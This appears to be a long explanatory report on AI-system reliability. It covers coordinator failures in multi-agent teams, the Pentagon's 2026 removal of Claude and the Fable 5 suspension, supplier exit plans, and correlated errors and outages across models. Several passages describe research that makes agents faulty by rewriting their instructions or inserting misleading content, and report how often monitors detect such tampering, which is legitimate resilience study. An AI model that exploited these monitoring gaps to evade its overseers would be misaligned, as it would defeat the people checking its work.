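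Here p₁ is the probability that the coordinator calls the first worker, and so on. The result is 0 if the choice is certain and about 2.8 if all seven workers are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues modelled this uncertainty as an oscillation that fades as the team solves the task, plus a part that grows as the coordinator accumulates text to read. When they replaced the workers' output with correct evidence, the fitted size of the oscillation fell from 3.16 to 0.49, so much of the coordinator's uncertainty came from the workers' output. The model deserves some caution because it has six adjustable numbers and the main analysis fits it to only six steps.

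Other researchers have found that a coordinator can protect a team from its workers' mistakes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made agents faulty either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. They then compared three team structures:

| Team structure | Average fall in accuracy |
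|---|---|
| A higher-level agent oversees the others | 5.5% |
| Agents discuss the task as equals | 10.5% |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the first result to the higher-level agent seeing several versions of the same answer, which makes a single agent's error easier to spot. A coordinator that gives each worker a different part of the task lacks this advantage. Seeing several versions also wouldn't help much if the higher-level agent were the faulty one.

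Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, also found that coordinators limit errors. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), they estimated that teams of independent agents multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. In a test of web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers outperformed teams with a strong coordinator in all three model families tested, which suggests that the workers' ability matters more than the coordinator's. However, teams with a coordinator averaged 27.7 turns per task, almost four times as many as a single agent. Letting the workers also talk to one another raised this to 44.3 turns without a significant improvement.

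These results are compatible with Zhu's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* models a team in which n workers each make an error with probability p, the coordinator catches a share d of the errors, and any error it misses ruins the result. This gives:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − d))ⁿ

With ten workers, a 2% error rate and no coordinator, the chance of failure is 18.3%. If a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors, the chance falls to 4.9%, about the same reduction that Kim and colleagues measured.

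This calculation assumes that the coordinator makes no mistakes. If it instead ruins 10% of tasks by planning badly, the team fails 14.4% of the time, and the coordinator is responsible for 69% of those failures, close to the share that Zhu and colleagues found. The team's failure rate is still lower than the 18.3% it would have without a coordinator. Removing the coordinator could therefore make the team worse even if it causes most of the failures. Removal would help only if the coordinator ruined more than about 14% of tasks.

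### Choosing answers without a leader

Another option is to let a group of agents choose the answer. In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, argue that several malicious leaders in a row can force the group to repeat the vote many times, and that a majority may accept a mediocre proposal because it never votes on a better one.

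In one alternative design, several workers answer the same question separately and a group of evaluators scores every answer. The system combines the scores using a *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores. When each evaluator gives an answer a single number, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose three honest evaluators score a good answer 15, 16 and 17 out of 20, and a bad answer 5, 6 and 7. Two dishonest evaluators each give the good answer 0 and the bad one 20. The bad answer then has the higher average, 11.6 to 9.6, but the good answer has the higher median, 15 to 7. Using the median works as long as most evaluators are honest and competent, but it can't help if most of them share the same mistake.

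Jo and Park report that their method selected better answers than voting on a leader's proposal. But many of their evaluators were much more capable models than the workers, which may account for some of the improvement. They also tested it on multiple-choice questions, which each worker could answer alone, whereas a larger project still needs someone to divide it up.

Agents can also vote on the plan. In the leaderless version of the system in *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), several agents propose plans and rank them all. The system repeatedly drops the lowest-ranked plans and lets the agents that proposed the others revise them, until one plan is left. On 200 questions that each required facts from two Wikipedia pages, leaderless teams answered 70.0% exactly right and teams with a coordinator answered 66.5%, a difference of seven questions that could be chance. The gap widened when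 each agent could see only half of Wikipedia. Leaderless teams then scored 56.0%, compared with 45.5% for teams with a coordinator. The leaderless teams took 54% longer in the first test and 75% longer in the second, so voting on the plan seems most worthwhile when no single agent has all the relevant information.

### Replacing a coordinator that has crashed

If a coordinator stops working, its team may lose the plan and the record of what the workers have finished. Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest regularly copying both to another agent. If the coordinator crashes after eight of ten steps, a standby can continue from the ninth instead of starting again. Raft's copied log protects a database in roughly the same way.

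PANDA detects crashes in a similar way. Each agent periodically sends another a message that requires a reply. If no reply comes, the sender asks several other agents to try, and the system declares the silent agent dead only if none of them gets a reply either. With one check per second, the expected time to detect a crash is about 1.6 seconds.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA by crashing at least one agent during every task. PANDA completed all the tasks, while three rival systems completed none. With a coordinator and access to all of Wikipedia, its score for partly or fully correct answers fell only from 74% to 72%. The published results do not show how often the crashed agent was the coordinator, so they are better evidence that PANDA can replace workers than that it can restart from a saved plan.

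A restart can also repeat work. If a coordinator paid a supplier and crashed before recording the payment, its standby would pay again. A database can discard an unconfirmed change, but the team can't take back money that has left the account. When PANDA's agents work in a chain, each reissued task carries a higher number so that the system can stop older duplicates, much as Raft's term numbers make an old leader step down. This prevents two agents from continuing the same work, but doesn't undo work already done.

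In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) propose reassigning roles. A monitor attached to each agent checks whether replies arrive on time and can also judge other agents' work. If an agent stops responding or repeatedly does poor work, a separate *meta-agent* creates a replacement with a revised description of the role. On a programming test, random crashes reduced MA-Mesh's accuracy from 75% to 71%. A system based on Huang and colleagues' remedies, in which agents challenge one another's answers and an inspector corrects messages, could not replace agents that had stopped responding, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 4%.

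However, Lee and colleagues assume that MA-Mesh's monitors and meta-agent never fail, and leave handling such failures to the underlying computer infrastructure. Although the team no longer depends on any one worker, it depends on the agent that replaces failed workers. Raft avoids this problem because any machine in the group can start an election.

### Noticing that a coordinator is wrong

A system can detect a coordinator's crash with only a clock and a rule about how long to wait. A coordinator that is wrong still answers on time, so this check misses the mistake. To notice it, someone must know the original task and be able to judge the plan, which takes much of the skill needed to coordinate.

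MA-Mesh's detection rates show the difference, although they cover the team's agents in general rather than coordinators in particular:

| What went wrong | Share of affected agents detected |
|---|---|
| The agent crashed | 100% |
| Random changes garbled its instructions | 81–94% |
| Random changes garbled its output | 75–98% |
| An attacker put misleading content in its output | 56–60% |

More capable monitors can help. When Lee and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, only for the monitors, accuracy with garbled output rose from 68% to 86%. With this change, the monitors detected fewer agents with garbled instructions, though accuracy still improved slightly.

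In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues at the company Anote (2026) found an even sharper contrast. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 perform a series of dependent calculations and introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs of each. When a tool failed visibly, Claude did the calculation by hand and always reached the right answer. When an instruction was ambiguous, it succeeded 30% of the time. It never recovered from corrupted information, conflicting results or acting too early. Trying again didn't help with these hidden faults because they were still there.

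The zeros result partly from the test's design, since one wrong number spoils every calculation that depends on it. But when Chen and colleagues presented the same calculations as a loan application, the three hidden faults still caused every run to fail. Their repair worked mostly because they gave the system reliable information, rather than because it found the errors itself.

Saved plans and standby coordinators are therefore little help against a bad plan. In the retailer's case, a standby that resumed from the saved plan would still leave out the lease penalty. Raft has the same limit. A leader that records the wrong price but sends its signals on time remains leader, and the followers store the wrong price too.

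A better protection is to have another agent check the plan against the original request before work starts. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues at the company Isotopes AI describe a system in which separate critics review plans, code and results. The team sets the criteria for success in advance, and any critic can veto work that doesn't meet them. They report that across 522 sessions with real users, the system caught more than 90% of errors before a user saw them, at an extra cost of 38.6%. The company was evaluating its own system, and the true rate would be lower if both the critics and the users missed some errors. A critic would catch the missing lease penalty only if it had the retailer's full request and the information that closing a shop can mean breaking a lease.

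## The Pentagon's reliance on Claude and the suspension of Fable 5

A well-designed team of AI agents can move its work to a standby coordinator in seconds, but in 2026 the US Department of Defense took about seven months to stop using one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, even though it already had contracts with three other suppliers. That June, users of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, lost access to it without notice.

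### How the military came to rely on Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how its use spread. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it got through Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

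OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar contracts, but in February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defence official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* said this was because Amazon supplied the largest part of the military's cloud computing, and Claude was the easiest frontier model to run on Amazon's systems. Nobody seems to have decided that the military should depend on one model. The Pentagon didn't know how much it relied on Claude and was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

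Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude went through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that organises intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, the military fed data from Maven into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

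### The dispute over limits on use

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. It said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) quotes the Pentagon's objection to a vendor inserting itself "into the chain of command". Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the negotiations, also feared that Claude might stop working during a mission. He said Anthropic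 had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier.

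On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an enemy tamper with military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Agencies that used it heavily, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. CBS News' *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that on the same night Sam Altman announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the classified network.

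Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, which is close to an accusation of hold-up. Anthropic was in a position to do this, as the only supplier of its kind on those networks. But it offered an orderly departure rather than threatening to withdraw Claude unless the Pentagon gave way, which would have been the clearest sign of hold-up. Its refusal can still look like hold-up to a customer with no substitute ready, who has to accept the supplier's terms or bear the losses of leaving. The Pentagon chose to leave, and it had bargaining power that few customers have because it could threaten to compel the supplier.

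### What had to change besides the model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, and according to the magazine it takes minutes on a classified network. The rest of the *switching cost*, the one-off cost of moving from one supplier to another, came from what people had built and learned around Claude.

Maven had prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. A workflow is a series of automated tasks, which might extract names from a batch of reports, compare them with a database and draft a summary for an analyst. A new model may lay out the names differently or omit a field that the database search needs, so someone has to adjust each step and retest the whole series. Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere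 stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

Defense One's sources said operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and rethink how they shared data with intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely as well. They would then have to check that the replacement models behaved as the military expected.

Any replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

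After months with Claude, users knew which prompts worked badly and which answers to check twice. They had to unlearn such habits when they switched to a new model, and those who had built the most elaborate workflows had the most to relearn. Kahn worried that users would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

Military Times reported that some staff were deliberately delaying, or "slow-rolling," the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Meanwhile, some people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

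### Seven months

The transition started slowly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations there off Anthropic's products. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

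An internal memo had given commanders 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's AI technology. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no workable alternative.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying all the Maven work had moved "months ago". On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after Hegseth's six-month deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

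| Forecast or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Defense One's sources: regaining a model as powerful on classified networks | 3 months or longer |
| Defense One's sources: replacing the capability | 12 months or longer |
| A contractor's chief executive: certifying a system that replaces an existing one | 12–18 months |
| Hegseth's deadline for ending use | 6 months |
| Announced end of use | 7 months and 8 days |

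The longest forecasts look too pessimistic, but they were not all about the same thing. The contractor, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security, was talking about certification, and the Pentagon has not said whether the new systems went through the usual process or a faster one. War and a public order from the president may also have sped up approvals.

The official account of Maven also conflicts with that of several people who told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before the announcement, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. They described Maven as one of the main ways it did so. Kahn thought removal took so long because Claude was deeply integrated into Maven. Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have moved Maven's standard functions early while some users kept older workflows, or the late use might have been mostly outside Maven. But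 Michael had reason to make the transition sound smooth because the Pentagon was defending its decision in court, while the BBC's sources were largely anonymous. The later date is safer to use for the department as a whole.

The Pentagon took seven months to stop using Claude, but replacing it may have taken more or less time, depending on when a substitute did the job equally well. Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Reuters' sources had said in the spring that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers. The models may have improved in between, though neither side published test results. One official told Vincent that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. The government system was an unclassified platform that, unlike Claude, could not run agents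 or read email, so the difference is weak evidence about the models themselves.

The announcement may not have ended all use. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all and answered, "Not for sort of war activities." He also excluded supply-chain work and anything Anthropic refused to allow. His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for other uses, such as the defensive cyber work with Anthropic's Mythos model that several agencies had been discussing.

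### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper hearing and lacked evidence that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government under the second law.

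The judges in the two cases disagreed less than it may seem, because they were applying different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", and that the majority held it does not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" more narrowly and thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

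Both cases depended partly on how much control a supplier keeps after delivery. According to the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter, update or shut down a model once it was installed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before using it. Michael's fear that Claude would be switched off mid-mission therefore had little technical basis, and the government backed away from the claim. The appeals court answered that Anthropic still shaped each new version through training, and that the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Users of an installed model are protected against sudden withdrawal, but they still need the supplier when the model becomes outdated.

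The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude while the second ruling stands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that this also exposes government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models to legal risk and disruption. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

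### Fable 5 and loss without notice

The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared to stop using it, but users of Fable 5 had no transition period. Although an export-control directive of 12 June 2026 concerned foreign nationals' access to the model, it made the model unavailable to everyone, including Americans, until 1 July.

A rule that bars only some users can easily lead a supplier to cut off all of them. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment details, which do not reveal citizenship. A business customer may also have hundreds of employees using one account, or build the model into a product for the public. Unless the supplier can separate permitted users from prohibited ones, the only sure way to comply at short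 notice is to shut out everyone.

Many civilian agencies had lost Claude almost as abruptly in February, because in practice they got no phase-out period. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services was disabling its version of Claude when it told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

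Notice shortens an interruption because the user can start replacing the model while it still works:

time without an equal model = the shorter of (length of the absence) and (replacement time − notice)

A company avoids an interruption if it gets more notice than it needs to replace a model. Suppose replacement takes 90 days. If the supplier permanently withdraws the model with 60 days' notice, the company spends 30 days without an equivalent model. If the model is suspended for 19 days without notice, as Fable 5 was, the company goes without one for all 19 days. A company that can switch in two days would have a two-day gap after a withdrawal or suspension without notice, and no gap with 60 days' notice.

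When a suspension has no announced end, users also have to guess whether switching is worthwhile. Suppose each day without the model costs a company $10,000, and switching takes ten days and costs $200,000. Including the ten lost days, switching costs $300,000, so it saves money only if the suspension lasts more than 30 days. A company that switched immediately would have spent $110,000 more than one that waited the 19 days. With a tested substitute that takes one day and $20,000 to bring in, switching saves money after three days, so the company hardly needs to guess. If the same supplier's older models stay available, one of them may be the cheapest substitute because the account and contract stay the same.

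### Several approved suppliers

In September Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. One of his reasons was that a single supplier might fall behind its rivals in quality. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies. Its earlier contracts with them probably helped it replace Claude within the year, but those contracts alone had not put their models on the classified networks.

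Using several suppliers adds a continuing cost for testing. If an institution has 50 workflows and each supplier releases four new versions a year, checking every workflow on every version takes 200 tests a year with one supplier and 600 with three. Staff must also learn how three models go wrong. The institution can save money by testing only its ten most important workflows on the second and third suppliers' models, which adds 80 tests a year instead of 400, but the other 40 workflows would then have no ready substitute.

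Having more suppliers does not guarantee the Pentagon more freedom in how it uses AI. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Altman said in February that the Pentagon agreed with such principles. These limits are similar enough to Anthropic's to suggest that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was partly about who would interpret the limits, or about how the two sides had treated each other. Still, with several suppliers, the Pentagon could end a similar quarrel by moving the work to another company, as long as the suppliers don't all refuse the same task or fail at the same time.

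### Portable workflows

An institution can also make each switch easier. It can keep its prompts, data connections and past results in its own systems, and send requests through software that translates them for whichever model it uses. The most useful thing to keep may be a set of past tasks with agreed correct answers. When a new model arrives, staff can run it on these tasks and see which workflows fail. Otherwise they have to discover its faults in live work, which was Kahn's worry.

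Workflows that can run on any model take longer to build and work somewhat less well, because they can't make full use of features that only one model offers. If a developer can build a tool in a day with Claude Code but needs three days for a portable version, making 100 tools portable takes 200 extra working days, to prepare for a supplier's departure that may never happen. Developers also tend to resist, because they have to do the extra work now and the institution benefits later. They will still have to rewrite some prompts when they switch models, because two models can respond differently to the same words.

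### Models an institution can run itself

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others can download and run the models on their own machines. A supplier cannot recall such a copy or change its behaviour remotely. The Pentagon had part of this protection with Claude Gov, but it lost the model because of its own government's decision, and no technical arrangement would have prevented the loss.

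A company that keeps computers ready to run a model pays for them even when no one is using them. Suppose a hosted service costs $10,000 a month, while suitable machines and the staff to run them cost $40,000. Keeping the machines and staff ready all year costs $480,000. If they are needed for only 19 days, that is about $25,000 for each day of use. Renting machines only in an emergency is cheaper, but the supplier's other customers may want them at the same time.

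The best downloadable models have tended to trail the best closed ones, so a replacement would still be somewhat less capable, though this may hardly matter for routine summaries. A sensible compromise is to keep a smaller model for the few tasks that can't stop and accept an interruption in the rest. The owner also has to secure its copy, which will slowly become a worse substitute if nobody updates it.

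### Exit plans required by law

Banks have to prepare for losing a supplier whether or not they think the expense worthwhile. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Its rules on technology services are broad enough to include a hosted AI model. If a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to:

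- have an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract;
- identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house;
- document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically.

The contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service for an adequate transition period. Before signing, the firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. European supervisors can oversee the suppliers the financial system depends on most, and they named the first 19 in November 2025.

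Britain divides the task between banks and their suppliers. The Bank of England's supervisors expect banks to have exit plans for their important outside services, including a plan for a "stressed exit" after a supplier fails. Under a separate regime for critical third parties, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025, suppliers must manage risks to their services, report serious incidents and be ready to end or transfer a service in an orderly way. These duties apply to a supplier only once the Treasury has designated it, so a bank can't assume that its AI company has them.

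Skipping the plan looks sensible to each bank because it saves money, while customers bear part of the loss if payments stop. The laws protect the public from that choice. Reading the plan aloud in a meeting takes little effort but is a weak test. A real test moves live or copied work to the substitute. If a bank does this once a year for 40 services, and each test takes three engineers two weeks, the tests take 240 engineer-weeks, or about five engineers working full time.

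Even a well-tested plan may depend on the supplier's cooperation. The transition period in a European contract would have suited a case like the Pentagon's, where the old model kept working while staff built replacements. It would be of little use in a case like Fable 5, because a contract can't require a supplier to provide what its government has forbidden. The bank would then need a substitute it can already use, or staff who can still do the work themselves.

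## Whether a second AI model is a real backup

A bank that keeps a second AI model ready is counting on the two models not to fail together. Engineers relied on the same assumption in the 1970s with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

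### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

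The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If the failures had been independent, the chance of two programs failing on the same input would have been the product of their failure rates. Over all pairs, that predicts about 130 inputs on which at least two programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

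Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would be wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, so a majority vote would remove about 95% of a single program's failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on only about one input in a million. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

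Supporters of the method objected to how the experiment was run, arguing that a more disciplined development process would have produced fewer shared faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that critics had misstated both the experiment and its conclusions. Knight and Leveson had tested one assumption on one problem and had never claimed that the method was useless.

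The critics were right that the size of the effect could be quite different for professional programmers or another task. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that working separately doesn't guarantee that programs will fail independently. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to particular faults and concluded that small changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would probably not have helped much. The programmers had often gone wrong on the same difficult parts of the problem.

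Testing can't always show whether two systems fail independently. Suppose two flight-control programs each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 100 million hours, and checking that would take more than 11,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for such systems neither experiments nor expert judgement can justify assuming independence.

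N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical work because writing several versions of a program was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the idea again.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Engineers often use a simple formula to estimate how common-cause failures, like the fire in the office full of key shares, affect two similar components:

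chance that both fail = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

Here p is the chance that one component fails, and β is the fraction of its failures that come from a cause the other shares. The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If each component fails 1% of the time and a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail 0.1% + 0.008%, or about 0.11% of the time. For two AI services that each fail 1% of the time, the formula gives:

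| Share of failures with a common cause | Both services down | Hours a year with neither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Half | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

As with the key shares, removing a shared cause helps more than adding another component. If the company added a third service and all three shared a tenth of their failures, it would still have no working service for about 8.8 hours a year. If it kept two services and halved the shared fraction, it would have none for about 5.2 hours.

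### How often language models make the same mistake

When two AI models both get a question wrong, they often seem to give the same wrong answer. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. This restriction keeps two good models from looking alike merely because both are usually right. On one set of questions, models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time. With four options, models choosing randomly among the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

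Models with the same developer or base architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for anyone choosing a backup.

Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. In simplified form, their measure is:

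similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. If each answers 90% of four-option questions correctly, both would be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong answer another 0.3% of the time, so expected agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is the excess over expected agreement divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.087 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.46. A score of 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical answers. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

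More recent results suggest that the problem persists. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

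The vote lost partly because weaker models could outvote the best one. But that can't be the whole explanation. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

Some of the apparent agreement between models may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had chosen wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. A mistake in the answer key would produce this pattern. Such mistakes would also make models look more alike as they improve. If 2% of the questions have a wrong key, two perfect models will each score 98% and seem to share every error.

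Wrong answer keys would not easily explain why models from the same developer agree more often. They probably agree partly because they share an origin, since a company may train several models from one base, and two products with different names may run the same model. Rival developers also collect much of the same text from the web, so a popular misconception can end up in all their models. Many developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on errors along with skills. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* therefore warns that systems built on different models can still share blind spots.

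Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer. The 27 student programmers did not share code or training data in the way AI models do, yet they still made mistakes in the same places. Comparing finished models can't easily separate these causes, because models from one developer usually share several of them.

### The morning three chatbots went down

A second model that makes the same mistakes as the first can still take over when the first is offline, unless the same cause stops both. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to fail at once. Their developers first reported problems between 6.23 and 7.45 am Pacific time, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

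The companies gave different explanations for their outages. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error for the failure of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, while Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. The same article puts Grok's outage at three hours and 37 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says SpaceX traced Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis. Some Gemini users also reported trouble, but Google never confirmed a full outage.

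None of these explanations identifies a layer that the three services shared. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers found no common cause, so the outages may have overlapped by coincidence or because of an unseen dependency.

The plausibility of a coincidence depends on how often each service fails. If each had 20 unrelated two-hour outages a year, all three would be down at once about once in 800 years. With 50 three-hour outages each, that would happen about once in 23 years. Partial failures may well be that frequent, and outages that cluster in busy hours would overlap more often still. One service's failure can also strain another that shares no equipment with it, because users switch between them. If one chatbot has four times as many users as another, and a quarter of them switch when it fails, the smaller service's load doubles.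 Nobody has shown that this happened on 3 September.

Buying from several suppliers did not protect everyone that morning. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from multiple companies, blamed the tool's problems on the failures of Grok and Claude. A product that divides its work among suppliers can stay partly broken if it cannot move work from a failed supplier to another.

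An outage on 23 July shows more clearly how a backup can fail when it shares infrastructure with the main model. According to OpenAI, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in one region. After service first recovered, the provider's automatic defences against attack caused a second wave of failures, and the incident lasted nearly seven hours. A customer whose backup model relied on the same provider's network in that region could have lost both models, even if rival companies had made them.

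### Insurers and linked losses

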